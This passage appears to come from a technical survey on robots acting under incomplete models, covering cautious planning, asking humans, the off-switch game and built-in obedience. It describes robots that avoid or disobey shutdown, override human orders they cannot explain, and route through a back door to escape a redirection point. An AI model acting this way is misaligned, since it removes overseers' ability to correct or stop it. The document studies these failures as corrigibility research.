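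The method first looks for features that help to predict the human's actions and that the robot's existing features don't already explain. It then labels both parties' mistakes. In the simulator, where it assumes that the robot acts optimally, it gives the human a blind-spot label wherever the human's predicted action is much worse than the robot's. In the human's demonstrations, where the human's action differs from the robot's, it labels the difference as the robot's mistake if one of the new features is present, and otherwise as a random human error. Two classifiers learn from these labels to predict each party's chance of being in a blind spot, and the party with the lower chance takes control.

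In a version of *Catcher* and a simulated highway, this rule earned nearly as much reward as a hand-off policy trained in the real environment, and much more than either party alone. Feature selection was essential because the trees were green in the simulator and red everywhere else. Without it, the robot took red trees as a sign of its own blind spots and always handed over control.

However, the rule for random errors would be harmful if the robot's sensors could not detect the hatch. The human's detours would not coincide with any new feature, so the method would label them as mistakes and favor giving control to the robot. The robot also mistook the detours for errors under inverse reinforcement learning.

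An error caused by a missing feature calls for better perception, while an error with another cause, such as a slip in execution or a flaw in the policy, calls for better training or help with attention. Bayesian inference can distinguish these two kinds of error, and has identified the blind spots of both reinforcement learning agents and human users.

The hand-off method also assumes that the robot and the human are never in a blind spot at the same time. If a cable has come loose across the long corridor and neither knows, the rule still gives control to whichever has the lower score, even if both scores are high.

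## Acting cautiously and asking under an incomplete model

A robot can learn from corrections only after someone objects to its behavior. Before that, it may know that its model is incomplete without knowing what is missing. It could plan for the worst case, assign some probability to harm its model doesn't describe, avoid changing its surroundings, or ask the human.

### Planning for the worst model

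A robot that distrusts its model can plan with a set of models, M, and choose the policy π whose worst result across the set is best:

max over π of [ min over ν in M of V_ν(π) ],

where V_ν(π) is the value of π in model ν. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe two papers from 2005, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui, that apply this idea to MDPs. The models in the set have the same states, but their transition probabilities can differ within some tolerance.

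Suppose the delivery robot's model has a "fallen" state, and the chance that the short corridor leads there could be anything up to ε. The short corridor is then worth 8 − 58ε in the worst case, so the robot goes the long way if ε is above 6.9 percent. But as with Karni and Vierø's "none of the above", this helps only if the robot uses a larger ε for the short corridor than for the long one. If ε is the same for both, the short corridor has the higher worst-case value for every ε below 1.

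The original robot has no "fallen" state, so the worst transition it can consider leaves it where it was. Cohen and Hutter make a similar criticism of the 2005 approach, which assumes approximate knowledge of the transition probabilities everywhere. The robot could get that knowledge only by observing every failure it is supposed to avoid.

Some earlier methods guard against the worst possible result, however unlikely. If each corridor carries any chance of a fall, these methods value both at −50, and the robot has no reason to prefer one. Cohen and Hutter cite 2003 experiments by Gaskett in which such extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

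### Harm that nobody has described

Cohen and Hutter's agent starts from a very broad class of models, so it doesn't need a list of failures. For their safety result, the class includes every world model that a program can compute within given limits on time and memory. The agent gives each model a starting probability and revises it by Bayes' rule. It then takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds β, and plans for the worst of them. It can also let a mentor, such as a human, choose an action, and is more likely to do so when the mentor seems able to get much more reward than the cautious plan would.

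The safety result concerns any event E that has never happened. The class contains the true model, μ, and another model, μ_E, which matches μ until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Since the two make the same predictions until then, no evidence can make μ_E less probable relative to μ. If β is high enough, μ_E stays in the set and any action that brings about E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore does something else or lets the mentor choose. The probability that it ever causes E for the first time by its own choice is at most

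(1 − β) / (c_E w(μ)),

where w(μ) is the starting probability of the true model and c_E is the starting probability of μ_E divided by that of μ.

The agent may have to be extremely pessimistic for this bound to be useful. Suppose w(μ) is 0.5 and c_E is 0.01. With β = 0.95, the bound is 10, which guarantees nothing. Lowering it to 0.05 requires β = 0.99975.

The theorem covers events that a program could recognize from the agent's history and next action. If the robot's camera registered the open hatch, "entering the short corridor after seeing this" would be such an event, and a sufficiently pessimistic robot would probably hold back even if nobody had told it what a hatch is. If every morning looks the same to the robot, the only recognizable event is entering the short corridor. The human does that on nine days in ten, which soon sets a precedent, and the theorem then no longer protects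 the robot.

### Inverse reward design

A robot can also be cautious about its reward function. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, whose robot will cross grass and dirt. She writes a reward function that favors short routes and discourages driving on grass. She doesn't think of lava, so when the robot meets some, the reward for crossing it is arbitrary.

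They propose that the robot treat Alice's reward function as evidence of what she wants. They assume she is likely to choose a function to the extent that it produces good behavior in the environment she had in mind. If a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the amount of grass crossed, the robot's belief about the true weights w is

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

Here w̃ is the set of weights Alice wrote, and φ̃ is the average of each feature when a robot follows those weights in her environment. β now measures how good a designer she is, and Z(w) adjusts for how well the other functions available to her would have done. Her environment has no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero and every weight on lava fits equally well. The robot therefore remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

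The robot samples several sets of weights and chooses the route whose worst-case reward is highest, because planning for the average reward would ignore this uncertainty. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim more generally as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the possible weights.

Suppose the delivery robot's designer tested it only in buildings without hatches, but its camera registers a square outline when a hatch is open. The robot considers weights of −58, 0 and +58 for this new feature equally likely. When the hatch is open, the short corridor is worth 8 on average but −50 in the worst case, so a risk-averse robot goes the long way. On other days there is no outline, so the short corridor is worth 8 under all three weights and the robot takes it. It earns the full 7.6 a trip without knowing what a hatch is.

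This result depends on how the designer codes the feature. If the code is 1 when the outline is absent and 0 when it is present, the unknown weight applies to the ordinary floor of the long corridor. On an open day, the long corridor's worst case is then −54, while the short corridor is still worth 8, so the robot takes the short corridor and falls in. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore measure rewards against a reference point, such as the starting state or the average features in Alice's environment. The average features worked best in their trials.

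Tests of the method used grid maps. The designer's map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 5 percent lava. The robot reliably avoided lava when it had a separate feature for it. In a harder version, the robot saw only 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a different distribution for each terrain. It still did about as well when the designer's reward used these numbers directly. All methods did much worse when the reward used a classifier that recognized only dirt, grass and targets, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target. The original delivery robot's single starting state hides the hatch in a similar way.

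Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs features that can express the true reward. Raw color values, for example, probably could not express it. The robot also avoids anything new, including "a giant pot of gold", so they suggest that it ask the designer follow-up questions.

### Penalties for changing the surroundings

A robot that doesn't know what people value could try to leave things as they are. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give the robot an extra reward for remaining able to do other tasks later. If it breaks a vase, for instance, it can no longer put flowers in it. The extra reward in state s is

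β D(s) Σ F(i) V_i(s),

where F(i) is the probability that the next task is i, and V_i(s) is higher the sooner the robot could complete that task from s. D(s) is 1 at the end of the current task and 1 − γ before that, and β now sets how much future tasks matter.

This can give the robot a reason to interfere. If a person is about to eat some sushi, the robot can preserve future tasks involving the sushi by taking it away. Krakovna and colleagues therefore count a future task only to the extent that it would still have been possible under a default policy, such as doing nothing. They compared four kinds of reward in small grid worlds. The table gives the average number of interferences or side effects per episode.

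| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins behind boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| For future tasks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| For future tasks, with a default policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rewarding the ability to return to the start failed in the last two worlds because the task required something irreversible. Once that reward was lost, the robot had no reason to avoid further damage. A neural-network approximation of the future-task reward was less reliable. With the approximation, the robot still caused about one side effect per episode in a world with three coins, where the exact method ran out of memory.

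If the delivery robot's model included falling, this method could make it avoid the hatch without anyone assigning a value to a fall, because a robot stuck in a hatch cannot do future tasks. But the original robot's model predicts that every trip will end in "delivered". *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* defines a side effect as a change in the real world, not in the robot's model, because an inaccurate model may fail to predict the change. Krakovna and colleagues' robots learned what their actions did by trial and error, over at least 50,000 practice episodes that began with random actions.

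Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, point out that such penalties do not directly apply if the robot's states don't match its environment. They also show that side effects can occur even when the robot's goal is sound. In Boston, for example, self-driving cars stopped for seagulls that would not move. People wanted the cars to avoid obstacles, but the cars lacked the knowledge that edging forward would startle the birds into leaving. The developers later added this knowledge.

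### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose the robot can ask the human whether the hatch is open, at a cost of 1 for the delay and the human's time, and the answer is always right. If the robot gives an open hatch probability p, asking is worth

8(1 − p) + 4p − 1 = 7 − 4p,

while the short corridor is worth 8 − 58p and the long one 4. Asking beats the short corridor when 54p is greater than 1, which means p is above about 1.85 percent. It beats the long corridor as long as p is below 75 percent.

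| Probability of an open hatch | Short | Long | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 4 | 7 | Short |
| 1% | 7.42 | 4 | 6.96 | Short |
| 5% | 5.10 | 4 | 6.80 | Ask |
| 10% | 2.20 | 4 | 6.60 | Ask |
| 80% | −38.40 | 4 | 3.80 | Long |

A robot that gives the open hatch zero probability is certain that the answer will be "shut", so it expects to gain nothing by asking. Severe hazards justify asking at lower probabilities. If a fall were worth −500, the robot should ask once the probability of an open hatch passed about 0.2 percent.

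If the human sometimes makes mistakes, asking is best over a narrower range of probabilities, mostly because the upper limit falls. Suppose the human overlooks an open hatch one time in ten. Asking is then better than taking the short corridor when the chance that the hatch is open is above 2.1 percent, and better than taking the long corridor only when that chance is below 32 percent. If the hatch is open more often than that, keeping away from it is better than relying on an imperfect answer.

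The robot could estimate the probability of the open hatch from records of other buildings. Suppose 5 percent of similar corridors contain an unmodeled hazard like this hatch, and the hazard is active one day in ten. The chance of meeting it on a given morning is then 0.5 percent, which is too low to justify asking every day.

However, the robot could ask once whether anything in the corridor might harm it. If the human mentions the hatch and the robot can add it to its model, the robot can then ask each morning and earn 6.6 a trip instead of 2.2. With a 5 percent chance of such a hazard, the first question gains an average of 0.22 a trip, which makes up for the reward lost by asking it within five trips. The question also shows the human that the robot doesn't know about the hatch.

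A blind-spot predictor could also provide a figure from earlier corrections, as could a broad class of models like Cohen and Hutter's. Designers can also give the robot a fixed number of questions to use, so that it asks regardless of what it believes.

### Choosing what to ask

A robot usually cannot ask about everything. One method covered in the survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues starts with a list of features the human might not want changed. The robot first looks for a plan that changes none of them, and asks which ones it may change only if no such plan exists. In a later version, the robot stops work if it cannot avoid side effects. The delivery robot would have no reason to ask, because the hatch isn't on its list and its plan seems to change nothing else.

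*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes a robot that keeps its task model and uses feedback to learn a separate penalty for side effects. The robot then chooses the plan with the lowest penalty among those whose task value is within a set amount, called the slack, of the best plan's. In the delivery robot's task model, the long corridor is worth 4 less than the short one. With a slack below 4, it would keep taking the short corridor even after learning how bad a fall is. The method is for side effects that are undesirable but not dangerous, such as dirt on a rug.

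Researchers tested several kinds of feedback in two simulated tasks, pushing a box and driving past puddles, using five 15-by-15 grids for each task. Mild side effects carried a penalty of 5 and severe ones 10. The robot needed the fewest samples when it learned from corrections. When it asked about randomly chosen actions and the person either gave exact penalties or rejected every harmful action, it avoided many side effects after 500 samples.

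The same paper proposes that the human change the environment instead. The robot shares sample routes from its plan, and the human makes small changes that prevent the harm. For example, the human could put a barrier across the short corridor on open days. The robot would not need to know about the hatch, but its model would have to allow for a blocked corridor.

*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) lets the robot choose both which states to ask about and what kind of feedback to request. It might ask a person to approve an action, correct it, choose the safer of two actions or demonstrate a safe one. The robot groups states by their features and asks more often about groups where recent answers contradicted its predictions. To choose a type of feedback, it weighs the effort required from the person, the chance of a reply and how well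 it has learned from that type before, with a bonus for types it has rarely used.

This robot initially assumes that all its actions are safe, and asks questions only because it has a budget for them. In four simulated tasks, its penalties for side effects were similar to or lower than those from other ways of choosing questions. Avoiding side effects made the robot complete some tasks less efficiently, as these averages over 100 trials show.

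| Robot | Cost of crossing a city | Cost of crossing a room with vases |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores side effects | 36.1 | 36.0 |
| Chooses its questions | 49.2 | 63.0 |
| Knows every side effect | 51.4 | 54.5 |

These tests used a program or recorded data in place of a person, and Anand and Saisubramanian assume that feedback is immediate and accurate whenever it is available. The robot also learns from only a few features. In the city, these are the surface type and whether there is a puddle, so the robot could not learn to avoid a hazard unrelated to either.

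### Proposing and testing what is missing

A robot can also guess what its model lacks and check the guess. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning*, present a system called HUME that does this in three steps:

1. A language model compares the task with the robot's world model and proposes what might be missing. It may suggest an object, a property of an object or an effect of an action, such as "this switch turns off the living-room light".
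2. A planner adds a test for each hypothesis. It charges ten times as much for actions involving an object with an untested hypothesis, so the robot tends to test early.
3. Image-recognition software judges the result. The robot adds confirmed hypotheses to its model, and asks the language model for alternatives to those that fail.

Xiao and colleagues compared planners that could not expand their model, planners that treated every guess as a fact, and planners that tested their guesses. Each type had two versions, one using a conventional planner and one using a language model to plan. One simulation involved stacking and treating blocks with machines, half of them unlabeled. Another had eight household tasks in each of five houses, with three trials per house. A real robot also attempted five tasks in a home, three times each.

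In the block simulation, planners consistently failed when they could not expand their model. Testing guesses worked better than accepting them as facts, and the household tests showed the same pattern. In a separate demonstration, a robot guessed that a microwave button would add 10 seconds, pressed it, saw the display rise by 5 and corrected its model. But testing guesses depends on accurate perception. In one failure, the robot mistook a fish burger for a chicken burger and went ahead with the wrong one.

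HUME would not discover the hatch, because it looks for knowledge that the robot needs to reach its goal, and the instruction has to name any missing concept. "Deliver this parcel" doesn't mention a hatch, and the robot already has a plan that seems to work. The planner also assumes that each test will confirm its hypothesis, which Xiao and colleagues acknowledge can be too optimistic when risks matter. Entering the short corridor to see what happens is not a safe test, unlike pressing a microwave button.

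### Objections to caution

A cautious robot may do nothing useful, and Gaskett's experiments and the avoided pot of gold give this objection some support. However, Cohen and Hutter prove that their agent eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor, while the chance that it consults the mentor falls to zero. It can outperform a mentor who chooses by coin toss between an action worth 1 and one worth ½, because it learns to take the better action more than half the time. But the proof sets no limit on how long this takes, and the agent's calculations are intractable except with very simple model classes.

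Asking can also be a way to be cautious without giving up much reward. In a building with no hatch, a robot that asks every morning earns 7 a trip instead of 8, whereas one that always takes the long corridor earns 4. In a building where the hatch is open one day in ten, asking earns 4.4 more a trip than always taking the short corridor. Asking every day therefore earns more on average than always taking the short corridor if more than about 18.5 percent of buildings have such a hatch. A robot that asked about every step could still lose too much reward, since ten questions a trip would subtract more than the delivery was worth.

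The other objection is that caution protects only against dangers someone has imagined. This is largely true of methods that plan with a set of possible failures or a list of features. Cohen and Hutter answer it best, because nobody has to describe the event their agent avoids, but the event must still be recognizable from the agent's observations.

Asking the human can protect against more dangers than acting cautiously, because only the human has to know about them. The wording of the question matters, though. If a hatch is open in the short corridor, "Is there any reason not to use the short corridor today?" should prompt the human to mention it, but "Shall I set off?" may not if the human thinks the robot already knows.

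## When the robot should leave the decision to the human

Suppose the delivery robot announces each morning that it will take the short corridor, then waits for the human's answer. When the hatch is shut, the human lets it go and the trip is worth 8. When the hatch is open, the human stops it. If a stopped robot stays where it is, the parcel doesn't arrive and the trip is worth 0, so deferring to the human is worth an average of 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.2. If the human can also redirect the robot to the long corridor, the average is 7.6, the most a fully informed robot could achieve.

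The robot can leave the decision to the human even if its model omits a hazard such as an open hatch. It only has to announce its plan in terms the human understands and obey the answer. The announcement also gives the human a reason to speak up, since a robot that proposes to drive into an open hatch probably doesn't know about it. But a robot planning with its own model may assign no value to waiting for the answer.

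### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduce this problem to a single decision. A robot has an action in mind whose value to the human is U, and it can do one of three things:

- act at once, without giving the human a chance to intervene, for a value of U;
- announce the action and wait, after which the human either allows it, for U, or switches the robot off, for 0;
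- switch itself off, for 0.

The robot wants whatever is best for the human but is unsure what U is. If π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U, waiting beats the better of the other two options by

Δ = E[π(U) U] − max(E[U], 0).

A rational human allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so the robot learns from the human's decision whether the action is a good idea. Δ is therefore never negative, and it is above zero whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

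A delivery robot that knows about the hatch but can't see it gives U a 90 percent chance of being 8 and a 10 percent chance of being −50. Acting is worth 2.2 and waiting is worth 7.2, so Δ is 5. The robot gains this much only because the human stops it for a reason. If a power cut stopped the robot one morning in ten regardless of the hatch, waiting would be worth 0.9 × 2.2 = 1.98, and the robot would do better to act.

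The original robot is certain that U is 8. It expects to get 8 whether it acts at once or waits for a rational human, so it is indifferent. Any doubt that the human is rational makes it prefer to act. If it thinks the human stops a good trip one time in a hundred, it values waiting at 7.92 and goes ahead. More experience makes this worse, because the human stops it one morning in ten for reasons its model omits. The robot will correctly come to value waiting at 7.2, but it will compare this with 8, when going ahead is really worth 2.2.

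Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention only in a footnote that a robot that knows exactly what the human wants might still need an off switch. It could lack a crucial fact the human has, and choose something the human knows to be disastrous.

A vague suspicion of danger is enough to make the robot wait for the human. Suppose it gives every action a 1 percent chance of some unexplained disaster worth −50. Going ahead is then worth 7.42 and waiting for a rational human is worth 7.92, so it waits. As Karni and Vierø's "none of the above" showed, a cautious robot could not use the same suspicion about both corridors to work out which one to avoid. A robot that defers doesn't need to work this out, because the human chooses the corridor.

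### When the human makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgment is poor, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch. To study less extreme cases, they assume that people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake, and that the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting is then

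Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C),

where π′(U) is how steeply the human's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. The first is what it gains because the human's decisions track the value of the action. A robot that is certain has a σ² of zero, so it has nothing to gain from waiting.

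*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a robot that estimates the human's preferences from what the human communicates. The robot never disables its off switch if the human is fully rational, but if the human is boundedly rational, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's preferences.

Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty made it defer more and achieve less, especially when it had many actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) calls this a fine balance, since a robot that is too uncertain always waits and is too inefficient to be worth having.

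The human's possible answers can also convey too little. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) describes a robot that works for 100 rounds and can do either action a, worth −1, or action b, worth 1. It proposes a in the first round, and the human tells it to shut down. Both do best if the robot disobeys, stays on and proposes b. If the human can also answer "wait", meaning "not that, but stay on", the robot no longer has a reason to ignore an order to shut down. Letting the human redirect the delivery robot, instead of only vetoing its choice, helps in the same way and is worth an extra 0.4 a trip.

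### When each sees something the other does not

The original game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In this version, the state of the world is random, and the human and the robot each receive an observation that may depend on it. The robot then acts, waits or switches itself off. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the action goes ahead. The corridor task fits this format if the action is taking the short corridor and the alternative is taking the long one, worth 4.

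The robot's observations are redundant if they add no information about the state once the human's observation is known. For example, a robot's view of a warning sign is redundant if the human can see the hatch itself. Garber and colleagues prove that when the robot's observations are redundant, some optimal pair of policies has the robot always wait, leaving the decision to the human. This holds even if the human doesn't know the full state or what the robot has seen. When the human's observations are redundant, some optimal pair has the robot never wait, so the human can leave the decision to the robot.

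The delivery robot sees nothing relevant and the human sees the hatch, so the robot can always wait, and the pair earns 7.6.

If each party has something to add, always waiting may not be best. In an example from Garber and colleagues, a human wants to delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the robot knows whether the code for deleting the files is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these payoffs:

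| The human sees | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the robot always waits, the human must decide based only on the version. Running the code is worth −1 on average with version 1.0 and 2 with version 2.0, so the human allows it only with version 2.0. The pair then earns (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average.

The human and robot do better if the robot runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The human still allows modern code only with version 2.0, and the pair earns (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. This is the best they can do without talking. When the robot waits, the human can now infer that the code is modern.

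A second example shows that a robot may defer less to a human who knows more. There are now three versions and two types of code, again with all combinations equally likely.

| Version | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version, the robot should always wait. The human allows the code only with version 2.0, and the pair earns 1. If the human sees the whole number, the robot should run type A without asking and wait only with type B. The human then stops type B on version 1.0 and allows it otherwise, so the code runs in every case except the one worth −5, and the pair earns 4/3. If the robot still always waited, they would earn only 7/6.

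Better information never lowers the payoff from the best pair of human and robot policies, but it can make the robot defer to the human more or less often. Garber and colleagues also show that a robot may defer less when it knows less. A robot that always defers may hardly ever do so once it can send the human one more kind of message. How often a robot defers is therefore a poor measure of how well it and the human work together. But Garber and colleagues caution that a payoff function may not capture everything people care about, so a robot that avoids its off switch to get a higher payoff can still be a concern.

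The same thing happens in the corridors if the robot can see crowds and the human cannot. As before, crowds make the short corridor worth 0 six days in ten, and the hatch is open on a quarter of the quiet days. The human, knowing only that the hatch is shut, values the short corridor at 8/3 and would choose the long one, so deciding alone would earn the human 4. If the robot instead takes the long corridor on crowded days and proposes the short one only on quiet days, and the human allows this whenever the hatch is shut, the human and robot earn 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 4 = 5.2.

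The original robot, given a crowd sensor, already makes exactly these proposals. It earned −0.2 on its own, but it earns 5.2, without learning anything about hatches, when a human can redirect it and understands that its proposal means the corridor is quiet.

### What an unaware robot makes of the same game

Garber and colleagues assume that the structure of the game is common knowledge. Each player knows the possible states, the payoffs and what the other can observe, knows that the other knows this, and so on. This assumption fails when the robot's model omits the hatch.

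The original robot's version of the game has only one state, so neither player can observe anything that matters, and both players' observations are redundant. By the theorem, the robot then has two optimal policies, always waiting and never waiting. A small penalty for waiting, or a small chance of human error, makes never waiting better. The theorem is correct in both models, but it supports deference only in the human's model.

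Telling the robot about a hazard doesn't remove the need to defer if the robot's world model omits that hazard. Garber and colleagues prove that if the human can pass on everything they observe, the robot never needs to defer, because it can make the decision itself. But if the robot's model doesn't include the possibility of an open hatch, the message "the hatch is open" doesn't refer to any state in the model. The robot can still follow the order "stop", because it refers to something the robot can do.

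The human needs accurate knowledge too. The off-switch game with partial information is a one-step case of a partially observable assistance game. Emmons and colleagues define partially observable assistance games as an extension of the POMDP to two players, who each have their own actions and observations but share a reward function with parameters only the human knows. They prove that a human who knows the game and the robot's policy can form accurate probabilities about the state of the world. A human who doesn't know the policy can still do this with accurate probabilities for each policy the robot might have. In the corridor example, the human's probabilities for the robot's policy are inaccurate because the human thinks the policy takes the hatch into account.

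Deferring to the human can fail because of this mistake. Suppose the human saw the hatch open yesterday evening, and 80 percent of hatches left open in the evening are still open the next morning. The short corridor then has an expected value of 0.8 × (−50) + 0.2 × 8 = −38.4, but the robot proposes it because it can't detect hatches. A human who knows this will redirect the robot, while one who thinks it checks for open hatches will conclude that a crew has shut this one and approve the route.

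A human who ignored what the proposal might imply would do better here. Garber and colleagues study such people as a more realistic model of limited attention, since experiments suggest that people who can't coordinate beforehand reason only a step or two ahead. But ignoring the robot's choice can also make things worse. With the crowd sensor, the human would then choose the long corridor every day, and the pair would earn 4 instead of 5.2.

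### Orders that make no sense to the robot

In the setups so far, the robot proposes an action and the human responds. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies the reverse, where the human gives an order at each step and the robot decides whether to follow it. The human and the robot share the same reward, a weighted sum of features of the robot's action. The human knows the weights θ, but the robot has to infer them from the orders. The human usually gives good orders but sometimes gives a poor one.

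Milli and colleagues define the robot's autonomy advantage as the extra reward it expects from using its own judgment instead of obeying:

Δ = E[R(robot's action) − R(human's order)].

If the robot's model is correct, its best policy never does worse on average than obeying the human. It does better if the human makes mistakes, because a robot that has learned what someone wants can correct a mistaken order. The more mistakes the human makes, the more the robot eventually gains over obeying, although it learns more slowly because the orders are less reliable evidence.

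The argument changes when the robot's model is wrong. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot acting on its estimate of the weights will never follow an order that isn't optimal under any of the weights it considers. Suppose there is a third corridor of medium length and the only feature in the robot's model is speed. The short corridor is best if the human likes speed and the long one is best if the human dislikes it, but no preference about speed makes the middle one the single best choice. If the human orders the robot to take the middle corridor because the hatch is open and the long corridor is blocked, the robot will refuse.

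The simulations of wrong models used ten actions and ten relevant features, all with randomly drawn values. The robot used maximum likelihood estimation, choosing the weights that made the human's orders most probable.

| Robot's model | Obedience | Autonomy advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Extra, irrelevant features | Higher than with the correct model | Positive, and eventually as high as possible |
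| Missing features | Lower than it should be | Sometimes negative |

Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should include too many features rather than too few. A missing feature can cause a large loss, as it does for the delivery robot. After a few months of orders, nine in ten of them for the short corridor, the robot infers that the human values speed and treats the other orders as mistakes. It then ignores the orders that would have kept it out of the hatch. It earns 2.2, but would earn 7.6 if it always obeyed, so its autonomy advantage is −5.4. An extra feature would help it in the long run only if that feature varied with the hatch.

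### A test for missing features

The lemma also suggests a way to detect a missing feature. A robot using the maximum likelihood estimate will follow the first order it receives if any weights, within a technical limit on their size, make that order optimal. Milli and colleagues therefore have the robot obey every order for an initial period. After each order, the robot estimates the weights from that order alone, as if it were the first, and checks whether it would have followed the order. If the share it would have followed is well below 100 percent, no weights can make some of the orders optimal, so the robot is probably missing a feature. From then on it obeys every order. In their simulation, with a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing and just as well when none were.

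Whether the test would reveal that the robot's model omits the hatch depends on what else the robot considers possible. If it thinks the human might dislike speed, an order to take the long corridor makes sense on its own. The orders conflict only when considered together, but the test checks each one separately. The robot therefore passes the test, starts to use its own judgment and falls into the hatch.

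If the robot assumes that the human likes speed, it can't explain an order to go the long way. If it tolerates fewer than one unexplained order in ten, one such order in ten is enough for it to fail the test. It then obeys every day and earns 7.6. But there is a 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, chance that the hatch is shut on all ten mornings of the trial, in which case the robot passes and makes its own decisions.

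*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) discusses the test as part of a wider objection that a system guarding against only some kinds of error in its model will still resist correction when the model has another kind.

### Obedience that does not depend on the model

Carey gives an example in which a risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. The human knows which case holds. In one robot in ten, a programmer's sign error makes the −50 look like 54, so the robot takes the risky action whatever the human says. There is therefore a 5 percent chance that the robot is faulty and the action is worth −50. This adds an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the human and robot can gain the rest of the time. Letting the human order a shutdown partway through doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey.

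Carey then has the designer program the robot to obey that order without evaluating it. The human tells the robot to take the safe alternative and shuts it down if it does something else. This earns 1 with a sound robot and 0 with a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. Carey argues that safety should rest on a single small module like this, which engineers can verify, because getting every part of a robot's beliefs and values right is much harder.

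Carey's example has an error in the reward function, but omitting a hazard from the world model affects the robot's willingness to obey in the same way. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) give conditions under which a robot in an assistance game will shut down when it should. One is that the robot knows what the human observes. The delivery robot doesn't know this, so under this approach too, someone must build obedience into it.

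Built-in obedience works only if the robot can't get around it. Suppose the delivery robot's route passes the human's desk, where it must obey any redirection. In the robot's model, the human sends it the long way one morning in ten for no reason, which lowers its average reward by 0.4 a trip. Using a back door that avoids the desk lowers the reward by only 0.3, so the robot expects to do better that way. But its actual reward would fall from 7.6 to 1.9.

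Carey considers rewarding the robot for accepting a shutdown. If this reward is large, even a sound robot shuts down at the first opportunity and does no work. If it equals the reward the robot expected from carrying on, the robot has no reason to resist once it reaches the point where the human can stop it. But it will still avoid that point if doing so brings even a small benefit. For the delivery robot, locking the back door is simpler.

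### The best robot to hand work to

A designer may want a different robot if they can rely on the human to step in. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies a human who looks at each case and either handles it or hands it to a machine, without reviewing what the machine does. The human and the machine see different features of the case, so each can tell apart some cases that the other can't.

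One example has 16 equally likely cases arranged in a grid. The human sees only the row, and the machine sees only the column. Each cell contains a number, which is the correct action for that case. The loss is the square of the difference between the chosen action and the correct one.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
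| Row 3 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Row 4 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The machine that works best alone picks the column averages, which are 14, 12, 40 and 10. With this machine, the human handles row 3, where the answer is always 40, and leaves the other rows to the machine. But the machine's answers in columns 1, 2 and 4 are then too high, because row 3 raised those averages. A machine that leaves row 3 out of its averages picks about 5.33, 2.67, 40 and 0.

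| Machine | Average loss alone | Average loss with the human |
|---|---|---|
| Best alone | 202 | 54.5 |
| Best with the human | 267.6 | 5.33 |

The human alone would have a loss of 204, so the better partner does worse alone than either the human or the other machine. Greenwood and colleagues show that the gap between the two machines, when each works with the human, can be arbitrarily large. Finding the best partner is NP-hard in general, but efficient methods exist for several broad classes of problem. Designers can also retrain a machine repeatedly on the cases people actually give it. This doesn't always find the best design, but it often did quite well in simulations.

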